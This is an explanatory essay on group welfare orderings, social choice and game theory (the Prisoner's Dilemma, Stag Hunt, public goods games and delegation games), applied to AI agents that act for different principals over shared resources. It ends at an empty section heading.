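# Group Welfare Orderings and Individual Preferences in Systems of AI Agents

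## A group's welfare ordering and its members' preferences

When a decision affects several parties, each has a preference ordering, which is its own ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. A welfare ordering ranks the same outcomes by how good they are for the group, based on how its members fare. The two often differ. This now matters in practice to people who build AI agents, because many agents work for different users and interact through a shared codebase, calendar or budget.

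*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) introduces test environments for such encounters. In one, four, eight or sixteen people send personal assistants to fill a shared food cart with a spending cap, so each person's dish leaves less money for the others'. In another, researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the chunks of text by which providers meter a model's work. One scenario has four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, whose 92 jobs would need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Each agent acts for one researcher, its principal, and the four agents have no common goal. Any plan leaves most of the work undone, and the four will disagree about which part. Nadia can rank the plans by what happens to her own jobs, but there is no answer to whether a plan is good for all four together until someone decides how to weigh her jobs against the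 others'.

Social choice theory studies this weighing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) describes the field as the mathematics of turning differing individual preferences into collective decisions. The field leaves open whether the members will act on those decisions. *Social Choice and Welfare* (Endriss, 2006) explains that autonomous agents in a multiagent system may not want to bring about the outcome that a welfare ordering ranks first, and that predicting what they do instead is a task for game theory.

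### Preferences and utilities

Most of the theory assumes that a preference ordering is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the party either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a party who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people break both rules. The usual argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps she has A again and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

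A utility function represents a preference ordering with numbers, giving higher numbers to better outcomes. If only their order matters, then 3, 2, 1, 0 and 100, 7, 6, −40 represent the same preferences. The numbers carry more information when they also represent preferences over gambles. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, their utility for B is exactly halfway between their utilities for A and C. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) restates the standard result that two utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles if and only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant can give the other. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is harmless when considering one party alone, but it matters when someone adds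 Nadia's numbers to Rosa's.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest useful example has two players, Row and Column, who simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that has language models play games like this one. Row's utility comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
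| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating costs a player one unit and gives the other player two. The two preference orderings look like this:

| Place | Row's ranking | Column's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Row alone defects (3) | Column alone defects (3) |
| Second | Both cooperate (2) | Both cooperate (2) |
| Third | Both defect (1) | Both defect (1) |
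| Worst | Column alone defects (0) | Row alone defects (0) |

The players agree about the middle of the list and have opposite views of its ends.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row one unit more in either case, so it is Row's dominant choice, meaning the choice that is better for a party whatever the others do. The same reasoning holds for Column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs, not the other's payoffs or even whether the other is rational.

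So both defect and get 1 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium in the game, because either player can gain a unit by defecting from mutual cooperation, and the lone cooperator in a one-sided outcome can do the same. An equilibrium is stable, but it may still be bad for the players. For this reason, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark built on two-player games, keeps its equilibrium measure separate from its welfare measures.

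Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both players from 1 to 2. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Pareto comparisons don't require comparing Row's units with Column's, but they rarely settle which of two outcomes is better. The four outcomes here make six pairs, and in five of them, moving from one outcome to the other helps one player and hurts the other. A full welfare ordering must rank those pairs too, including whether mutual defection is worse for the group than one player exploiting the other.

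### Three welfare functions

Formally, a welfare ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of lists of utilities, with one number in the list for each member. The easiest way to get one is a welfare function, a formula that turns each list into a single score. Write *u*₁ to *u*ₙ for the utilities of the *n* members in some outcome. The three formulas that come up most often are:

- Utilitarian: *W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ
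- Egalitarian: *W* = the smallest of *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ
- Nash: *W* = (*u*₁ − *b*₁) × (*u*₂ − *b*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *b*ₙ), where *b*ᵢ is a stated baseline for member *i*

The utilitarian function, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, depends only on the members' total welfare. The egalitarian function, inspired by John Rawls, depends only on the welfare of the worst-off member. The Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the members' gains over their baselines, so it depends on both the total gain and how evenly the members share it. For example, two gains of 4 score 16, while gains of 2 and 6, which have the same total, score 12.

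Cobben and colleagues set the baseline at each player's lowest payoff in the game, which is 0 for both players here. A product makes sense only if nobody ends up below the baseline, because two members who each fall 3 units short would score (−3) × (−3) = 9, the same as if both had gained 3.

Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formulas give these scores:

| Outcome | Utilities (Row, Column) | Sum | Minimum | Product, baseline 0 |
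|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Row alone defects | 3, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Column alone defects | 0, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three functions rank mutual cooperation first, though neither player does. The sum ranks the two one-sided outcomes tied for second and mutual defection last, while the minimum and the product rank mutual defection second and the one-sided outcomes tied for last.

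How a welfare function ranks the outcomes below the best one matters when the best one is out of reach. Suppose Column is certain to defect, and Row wants to do whatever is best for the pair. Under the utilitarian function, Row should cooperate, because the total is then 3 rather than 2. Under the other two functions, Row should defect, because cooperating would leave Row with nothing. So even in a game with four outcomes, an instruction to do what is good for the group is incomplete unless it specifies a welfare function.

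In the one large count available, Cobben and colleagues found that the three functions pick the same best outcome in 90% of 1,535 scenarios. Every exception comes from the game of Chicken, where the sum often ranks mutual cooperation equal to an outcome in which one player gives way. But all their games are symmetric, with two players in interchangeable positions, and in such games the outcome with the highest total often also treats the players evenly. That overlap is unlikely when researchers share a token budget, because one researcher's jobs may be worth far more than another's.

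The arbitrary zero and unit of a utility function also affect the group ranking. If all of Row's payoffs are multiplied by ten, Row's preferences stay the same and Row still defects. But mutual cooperation now sums to 22 and the outcome in which Row exploits Column sums to 30, so the utilitarian ranking now puts that outcome first. The ranking by product doesn't change, because every product grows tenfold. If 5 is instead added to each of Row's original payoffs, the sums all rise by 5 and keep their order. The ranking by minimum changes, because the outcome in which Column exploits Row becomes (5, 3), with a minimum of 3, and overtakes mutual cooperation at (7, 2). The ranking by product again stays the same if the baseline is Row's lowest payoff, since that rises by 5 too.

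The product's weakness is that its ranking depends on the choice of baseline. If the payoffs stay at their original values but both baselines fall from 0 to −2, mutual defection scores 3 × 3 = 9 and a one-sided outcome scores 2 × 5 = 10, so exploitation now ranks above mutual defection, as it does under the sum. The sum requires a unit of utility to mean the same for every member, the minimum requires members' utility levels to be comparable, and the product requires agreement on the baseline from which gains are measured. Observing how Row and Column play would not establish any of these conditions. They depend on some further judgement, and social choice theory has theorems on which judgements lead to which function.

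The minimum also has the defect that it can stay the same when one member gains and nobody loses. In an example from Endriss, Ann and Bob divide a piano, a vase, a carpet and a lawnmower. Ann has utility 10 if she gets the piano and 0 otherwise, whatever else she receives. Bob gets 5 for every item. If Ann takes the piano and the vase, and Bob takes the rest, both have 10. Giving the vase to Bob raises him to 15 and leaves Ann at 10, so the egalitarian function has the same value for both allocations. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off members, then the third, and so on. Endriss also sketches a proof that no welfare function can represent leximin, which is one reason to keep the terms "welfare ordering" and "welfare function" distinct.

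### What a member prefers and what is good for it

So far, a higher utility has meant that a party is better off. But a utility function represents what a party prefers, and people do not always prefer what is good for them. Economists tend to use one ranking for both preferences and welfare. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* describes how they explain a person's choices by her preference ranking and then, in welfare economics, aim to move her up that same ranking.

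The economist Amartya Sen attacked this habit in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). He thought that anyone who saw no need for the distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to a division of motives into self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen's example, quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), is torture. If knowing that others are tortured makes you sick, your wish to stop it is sympathy, and stopping it makes you better off. If you feel no worse but think it wrong and would act to end it, that is commitment, which "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

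What a person prefers and what makes her better off can differ even in ordinary tasks for AI assistants. In some of the group bookings that Paliskara and colleagues set up, one traveller asks to pay more than an even share so that the others pay less. An agent that arranges this gives her what she prefers, but whether it makes her better off depends on what a person's good consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three views. If her good consists in material conditions, she is worse off because she has lost money. If it consists in getting what she wishes for, she is better off. If it is a state of mind such as happiness, the answer depends on how she feels afterwards. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) lists a further rival, on which goods such as health, education and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. The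 same booking gets a different utilitarian score depending on which of these the utilities measure.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument that each player will defect relies only on the players' preferences, whatever those preferences are about. Two agents raising money for different charities can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if neither is selfish. The claim that mutual cooperation would be better *for* both players needs the further premise that their preferences track what is good for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) questions this premise in the case of AI because preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want, and adds that maximising preference satisfaction ignores distributive justice. The objection about distributive justice applies better to the sum than to the other two functions.

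What is good for the group is also distinct from what a member prefers, although a member may well have a view about it. John Harsanyi, whose work Sen considered an advance, gave each person two preference orderings, one subjective and one ethical. Row can sincerely believe that mutual cooperation is the best outcome overall and still defect, because Row acts on the subjective ordering.

### Whose welfare counts

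A welfare function needs a list of members before it can produce a score. Baum (2020), writing about AI that would follow society's aggregate ethical views, calls the choice of members the question of standing, and separates it from how to measure each member's view and how to combine those views. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) likewise has designers decide who the stakeholders are.

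With AI agents, there are at least three candidates for the group: the agents, their principals, and everyone the outcome affects. Sourbut and colleagues handle the first two by writing two payoff tables for one game, one for the agents and one for their principals. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. If a car's objective favours the motorway but its passenger would rather see the sea, the best routes by the cars' table may not be the best by the passengers' table, so it means little to say that the system "did well" without specifying which table is used.

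Neither table includes bystanders. In one scenario from Cobben and colleagues' benchmark, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state decides the same. The benchmark's welfare score combines only those two players' payoffs, so civilians in either country count only to the extent that a player's payoff reflects their interests. The story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name also leaves out bystanders. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the prisoners have robbed a bank, and "cooperation" means that both keep silent and receive token sentences. Suppose the public is a third member of the group, with a utility of −3 if both robbers keep silent and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian score of mutual silence then falls from 4, the highest of the four outcomes, to 1, the lowest.

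## When the two rankings diverge and when that makes a Prisoner's Dilemma

Members of a group can rank outcomes differently from its welfare ordering without the group losing anything. A group can also miss its best outcome even when every member ranks that outcome first. Neither is enough for a Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires particular payoffs that most conflicts of interest don't have.

### The payoff conditions

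Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in a symmetric two-player game. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. For Row and Column, T was 3, R was 2, P was 1 and S was 0.

Because T > R and P > S, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get P. Because R > P, both rank that result below mutual cooperation. Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, reduces the definition to two conditions, that defection is dominant for each player and that mutual defection is Pareto-inferior to mutual cooperation.

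Ordinary trade can have this structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both give, each has 2, and if both keep, each has 1. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 3. These are the same payoffs as Row and Column's, so unless something makes both of them give, Bill and Rose each keep their own cap.

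Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S. If T rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players could toss a coin to decide which of them defects. Each would then expect 2.5, which is more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Even without a shared coin, they would expect 2.125 each if both privately cooperated with probability ¾. The condition rules out such games, so that mutual cooperation has the highest total. Unlike the chain of inequalities, it depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, so it requires utilities that represent preferences over gambles.

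### Disagreement without a dilemma

Suppose Row and Column divide four units of some good, and each can either hold back or grab.

| | Column holds back | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row grabs** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Row's favourite outcome is Column's least favourite, and the egalitarian function ranks the even splits above both one-sided outcomes. Grabbing is dominant, as defection was. But if both players grab, each gets 2, the same as if both had held back. The payoffs in every outcome add up to 4, so neither player can do better than this without the other doing worse.

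Now suppose that grabbing uses up half a unit of the grabber's share. A lone grabber gets 2.5, two grabbers get 1.5 each, and the payoffs for holding back don't change. That gives T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1.5 and S = 1, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players disagree as before, but grabbing now destroys some of the good.

### Agreement without success

In the Stag Hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives these payoffs:

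| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters rank the shared stag first, as does any sensible welfare ordering, and hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium. Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The hunters can therefore fail to coordinate even though their interests don't conflict. Hunting stag is the better choice on average only if the other hunter will join in with a probability above ¾. This requirement is harder to meet in larger groups. If four hunters must all take part, and each of the others is independently 90% likely to turn up, the chance that all three do is about 73%, so a careful hunter goes after hare.

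Chicken and Battle of the Sexes combine conflict with a need to coordinate. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or go straight (defect). The order of the payoffs is T > R > S > P, for example 3, 2, 1, 0. Because a crash is now the worst outcome, the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, so defection is no longer dominant. In each of the two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and they may crash if both go straight to get it.

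In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and 0 each if they go separately. If they can't communicate, one equilibrium is for each to go to their own favourite with probability ⅔. They then meet four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of ⅔, which is less than the 1 they would get by going together to the event they like less.

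| Game | Same first choice? | Equilibria without randomising | How both can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Both defect | Each makes the dominant choice |
| Fixed sum | No | Both grab | They can't |
| Chicken | No | One gives way (two versions) | Neither gives way |
| Battle of the Sexes | No | Both at one event (two versions) | They go to different events |
| Stag Hunt | Yes | Both hunt stag, or both hunt hare | Each doubts the other |

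A promise or a conversation may be enough to secure cooperation in the Stag Hunt, because a hunter who expects the other to keep their word wants to do the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who believes the other's promise still does better by defecting. Pettit accepts that talking can help, but only if it changes the payoffs, for instance because a player who has promised minds breaking their word.

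### More than two players

The standard version for groups is the public goods game. Each player has an endowment and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot grows by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who put nothing in. With four players, 10 units each and a pot that doubles, one player's payoffs are:

| Other contributors | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
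|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

Each contributed unit becomes two, but only half a unit returns to the contributor. A player therefore always ends with 5 more by keeping the endowment of 10 than by contributing it. So nobody contributes and each player ends with 10, although each would have 20 if all contributed. In general, the dilemma arises when the multiplication factor is more than 1, so that contributions raise the group's total, and less than the number of players, so that each player loses by contributing.

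In large groups, contributors receive almost none of the benefit they create. Kaminski (2019) imagines a city of a million drivers in *Erosion of Belief in "Social Rationality"*, where a pollution filter costs $100. Each filter produces clean air worth $1,000 to the city, but the buyer receives only a tenth of a cent of that and ends up $99.999 worse off. If everyone buys a filter, each driver is $900 better off than if nobody does.

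Groups also find it harder to retaliate. If one of the four players keeps their endowment, the other three still get 15 each. They could punish the defector by keeping theirs too, but they would then get only 10 each, so the threat isn't very believable. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector pushes the other player below the payoff from mutual defection, so the victim loses nothing by defecting in return. Pettit calls the first kind of defector a free rider and the second a foul dealer. Large groups can have foul dealers too, such as the one person who stays armed after everyone else has disarmed.

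Retaliation matters because most pairs meet more than once. Suppose Row and Column play repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium if each round counts at least half as much as the one before it. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Kaminski cites a theorem that any equal payoff between P and R can arise in equilibrium if players care enough about the future. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but not the predicted result. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) concludes that true two-person dilemmas are rare, since one person's choice usually affects what the other does later. He thinks many-person versions are extremely common, because in a large group one person's choice hardly changes what most others do.

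Full cooperation isn't always the group's best outcome, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if every herder keeps their cow off a common pasture, the grass stays in perfect condition but nobody benefits from it. Similarly, if all the researchers who share an overnight token budget hold back their jobs, the tokens go to waste. The group does best with moderate use, and someone then has to decide who gets to use the resource.

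### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose when its members choose separately. It is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the group could achieve. A value of 1 means that the group loses nothing in any equilibrium.

In one of Parfit's examples, each commuter travels faster by car, but all of them would travel faster if everyone took the bus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 commuters use one road. When *x* of them drive, a car journey takes 20 + 0.4*x* minutes and a bus journey takes 30 + 0.4*x*. A commuter who switches from bus to car saves 9.6 minutes, because the car is ten minutes faster but adds 0.4 minutes of traffic. The switch also adds 0.4 minutes to each of the other 99 commuters' journeys, or 39.6 minutes in all. Driving is dominant, so everyone drives and takes 60 minutes, for a total of 6,000.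 If everyone took the bus, each would take 30 minutes, for a total of 3,000, which is the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is 6,000 ÷ 3,000 = 2.

This ratio makes sense because minutes have a true zero, which utilities generally lack. Even with minutes, the ratio depends on what the analyst counts. If every commuter also has an hour's train ride, the totals become 12,000 and 9,000, and the price of anarchy falls to 1.33, although each person still loses the same half hour. The ratio also doesn't distinguish bad incentives from mistrust. The Stag Hunt has a bad equilibrium too, but the hunters can reach their best outcome under the existing rules, whereas the commuters need something like a toll to make driving less attractive.

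### Rousseau's general will

Philosophers discussed the gap between individual and collective interest long before game theory. Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the will of all, which is the sum of people's particular wills. Runciman and Sen (1965) use the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain this distinction in "Games, Justice and the General Will", translated into German as *Spiele, Gerechtigkeit und der allgemeine Wille*. Their prisoners get two years each if neither confesses and six each if both do. If only one confesses, he gets one year and the other gets ten. Each prisoner's particular will is to confess, while the general will is that neither should. Both would therefore appoint someone to stop them from confessing, which gives a plain meaning to Rousseau's remark that citizens may be "forced to be free".

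On this reading, each prisoner keeps one consistent ordering and doesn't need a second set of values like Harsanyi's ethical ordering. The conflict is between what separate choices produce and what an enforced contract would produce.

The general will in this sense covers only changes that benefit everyone. Runciman and Sen accept that it gives no guidance in a zero-sum game, except where rules for sharing out losses serve every player's long-run interest. Even when everyone would gain from a change, it may not determine which change to make. In their example, some of a country's drivers have the steering wheel on the left and others on the right. Everyone prefers any rule of the road to none, but the two groups want opposite rules, as in Battle of the Sexes. Runciman and Sen suggest a majority vote, or a coin toss if the vote is tied.

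This may be too thin an interpretation of Rousseau. Van der Veen (1980) argues in *Mutual Advantage and Equality in Rousseau's General Will* that the general will contains two values, mutual advantage and social equality, which are in tension. On either reading, mutual advantage alone can't supply a welfare ordering, for the same reason that Pareto comparisons can't.

### Ranking whole orderings

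Sen also looked for a way out that doesn't need an enforcer. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, describes two games that Sen introduced in 1967 while studying how much a society should save. The "isolation paradox" is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. In the "assurance problem", cooperating becomes a player's best choice if all the others cooperate, and defecting is better otherwise. The two-player versions, which Pacuit, in *Rationality (Lecture 14)*, sets side by side, are almost identical:

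| Outcome for a player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Defects alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates alone | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is that the top two places have changed over, which turns the dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt.

Sen proposed in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) that people can rank whole preference orderings as well as outcomes. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes, for example, has one ordering and would rather have another. Two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma might likewise think it morally better to have assurance-game preferences. If both act as if they had those preferences, and each trusts the other to do so, they cooperate and get 3 each instead of 2, even by the preferences they actually have. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen calls such rankings of orderings "meta-rankings" and uses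 them to describe people who act from commitment.

The proposal explains how cooperation could be reasonable for people who would still privately prefer to exploit each other, but it doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. Someone acting on the assurance ordering will still defect if they expect the other to, and someone who keeps their original ordering can gain by defecting against a cooperator. Hammond also finds that in large populations, rewarding people for how widely others follow a rule barely changes any one person's incentive, because one person has little effect on how widely others follow it. Defection stays dominant unless the reward jumps when everyone complies.

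### Aims that defeat themselves together

Parfit calls a theory about how people should act "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims under the theory are certain to be worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. The theory that each person should do what is best for themselves meets this description in any Prisoner's Dilemma.

Much of ordinary morality can also create a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it tells people to look after their own children, clients or fellow citizens first. In one of Parfit's cases, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who saves their own child has one more surviving child. But if both parents do this, only two children survive, whereas six survive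 if both save the other's children. The dilemma arises because the parents have different aims, even though neither is selfish. Lawyers who each put their own client first can likewise leave both clients worse off than if both had cooperated, and AI agents that serve different principals may do the same.

If both parents had the single aim of saving as many children as possible, this dilemma would disappear. Parfit says that theories which give everyone common aims can't be self-defeating in this way. They can still fail in other ways, as when two hunters with the single aim of catching the most food both settle for hare. Parfit's definition excludes this failure because it isn't certain to happen. Two hunters who both go for the stag are following the same theory just as successfully.

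Parfit doesn't conclude that self-interest is irrational, because it is a theory about what each individual should do, and each individual who follows it does better than they otherwise would. He adds that, under the theory, people choosing a code to teach in schools should vote against teaching self-interest. He is harder on ordinary morality, because he thinks a moral theory should work when everyone follows it. He revises it so that when favouring one's own people is self-defeating, everyone should ideally stop doing it. When some won't, each person should still contribute if enough others do that the contributors' own people end up better off than if nobody had contributed. In the four-player public goods game above, that takes three contributors, who get 15 each instead of 10. Two contributors would get 10 each, the same as if nobody had contributed.

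### If the payoffs already include everything

Some game theorists think this search for a way out is confused. A player's payoffs are supposed to reflect everything the player cares about, including loyalty, guilt and promises. A prisoner who would rather stand by his partner than go free doesn't have T > R, so he isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. For anyone who is, defecting is correct. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, reports that most game theorists accept only this answer, and that Ken Binmore is adamant about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Binmore and Robert Sugden have also argued that if the dilemma were a problem of how to cooperate, it would have no solution.

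The objection is right about what each player should do, at least if players should choose whatever gives them the highest payoff given what the other does. But by the same payoffs, both players prefer mutual cooperation to the outcome they get. Runciman and Sen's prisoners can fully accept the objection and still want someone to stop them from confessing. If anything, the objection strengthens the case for a mechanism, since it implies that better reasoning by the players won't help.

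It also makes real Prisoner's Dilemmas harder to identify. Prison years, dollars and points in an experiment are not payoffs in this sense. When two people cooperate in a game whose stated numbers form a Prisoner's Dilemma, they may be making a mistake, or the numbers may leave out something they care about. Caring about others doesn't always remove the dilemma, though. Pettit imagines two prisoners who each care only about the other's sentence. The prosecutor tells each of them that confessing will shorten the other's sentence, whatever the other does. Both confess out of kindness, but both would have preferred the outcome in which neither confessed.

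Sen's work suggests another difficulty. If theorists define payoffs so that they always match what a player would choose, "each will defect" is true by definition. But this doesn't settle whether mutual defection is also *bad for* the players, especially if they act from commitment.

Other critics reject the way the players reason. Amadae describes a "team member" who asks what the two of them should do, sees that they do best by staying silent, and does her part. Michael Bacharach studied this kind of reasoning, which standard game theory leaves out by having each player maximise separately. The team member can accept the payoff table as it stands, but she rejects the idea that she should choose only by comparing her own two options while holding the other player's choice fixed.

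A different argument applies to players who are very alike. Suppose Row thinks that Column will make the same choice as Row with probability *q*. In the original game, Row's expected payoff is then 2*q* from cooperating and 3 − 2*q* from defecting, so cooperating looks better if *q* is above ¾. Opponents reply that Row's choice doesn't cause Column's, and that Row gets one unit more by defecting whatever Column does. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that each view still has committed supporters. The dispute is easier to settle if the players can inspect each other. Hammond describes a variant from 1988 in which the players are two computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program can then be written to cooperate if the other is an exact copy of itself and to defect otherwise. If one were changed to defect, the two would no longer match, and the other would defect too.

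## Agents that serve their users faithfully and still fail the group

An AI agent can fail its principal by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing the right one badly. But a group of principals can do badly even when every agent does exactly what its own principal wants. Sourbut and colleagues call an agent's failure to act on its principal's preferences a problem of control, and the agents' failure to work well together a problem of cooperation. They separate the two with a model called a delegation game.

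A delegation game has *n* principals and *n* agents, one for each principal, and only the agents act. The agents' payoff table determines what they do, and a second table gives the principals' payoffs. Group welfare is average utility, which ranks outcomes the same way as total utility when the membership is fixed. *W* denotes the agents' average utility and *Ŵ* the principals'.

### Two cars and two roads

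In the example of the two self-driving cars, Sourbut and colleagues give a car a payoff of 6 for taking the motorway (A) or 2 for taking the beach road (B). If both take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose for now that each passenger's payoffs are the same as their car's, so control is perfect. Taking the motorway is the dominant strategy, because a car gets 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes it too, and 6 rather than 0 if the other car doesn't. Both cars therefore take the motorway and average 3, although they would average 4 if only one did.

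Welfare is lost here even though the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cars avoided the motorway, each would get 0 instead of the 3 it gets when they share it. Splitting up isn't a Pareto improvement either, because the car that moves to the beach road drops from 3 to 2, and its passenger could reasonably object. The egalitarian function also ranks sharing higher, since the worse-off car gets 3 when they share the motorway and only 2 when they split.

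If the passengers can trade utility like money, a side payment can make the split better for both. Suppose the car alone on the motorway pays *p* to the car on the beach road. The payer keeps 6 − *p* and the other gets 2 + *p*, so both do better than 3 when *p* is between 1 and 3. At *p* = 2, each has 4. The split is then also an equilibrium, because the car on the beach road would drop from 4 to 3 if it joined the other on the motorway. Tossing a coin for the motorway would give each car an expected 4 without a payment, but the loser could gain by taking the motorway anyway.

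### Measuring control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues divide control and cooperation each into a question of alignment, which concerns preferences, and a question of capability, which concerns how well the agents act on them. That gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment = 1 − ½ × the distance between an agent's rescaled utilities and its principal's
- Individual capability = (the agent's payoff − its worst available payoff) ÷ (its best available payoff − its worst), holding the other agents' choices fixed
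- Collective alignment = 1 − the average distance between each agent's rescaled utilities and the group's, with more weight on agents whose utilities have a larger scale
- Collective capability = (*W* achieved − *W* in the worst equilibrium) ÷ (highest possible *W* − *W* in the worst equilibrium)

The last formula applies to agents with perfect individual capability. It resembles the price of anarchy, but it uses a difference instead of a ratio, so *W* doesn't need a true zero. When agents make mistakes, the starting point for *W* is lower.

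Rescaling removes the arbitrary zero and unit from each utility function, so that two functions match exactly when they represent the same preferences over gambles. The two passengers show how this works, because in the original example they don't share their cars' preferences:

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

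Passenger 1 likes the beach road best when the other car is on the motorway. To compare this passenger with car 1, we subtract the midpoint of each one's range of payoffs, which is 3 for both, and divide by the largest number left. For the outcomes AA, AB, BA and BB, this gives 0, 1, −⅓ and −1 for the car and −1, 0, 1 and 0 for the passenger. If we measure distance by the largest gap at any outcome, it is 4⁄3, at BA. Individual alignment is 1 minus half this distance, or 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. Car 2's individual alignment is ⅚, and the two cars' collective alignment is ⅓.

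When both cars take the motorway, the passengers get 2 and 3. They would get 4 and 6 if car 1 took the beach road alone. Car 1 would make that switch if it shared its passenger's preferences, so better control is enough here. Better cooperation between the existing cars might not be, because the cars' own payoffs total 8 whichever car takes the beach road alone, while the passengers' payoffs total 10 if it is car 1 and only 6 if it is car 2.

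A car that agrees to take the beach road while the other is on the motorway is choosing its worse reply, so the formula for individual capability would give it a score of 0 even though it is doing its part. Individual capability makes more sense as a measure of how well an agent does when it acts alone, and Sourbut and colleagues estimate the measures from separate observations of agents acting alone and together.

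### Perfect control with almost total loss

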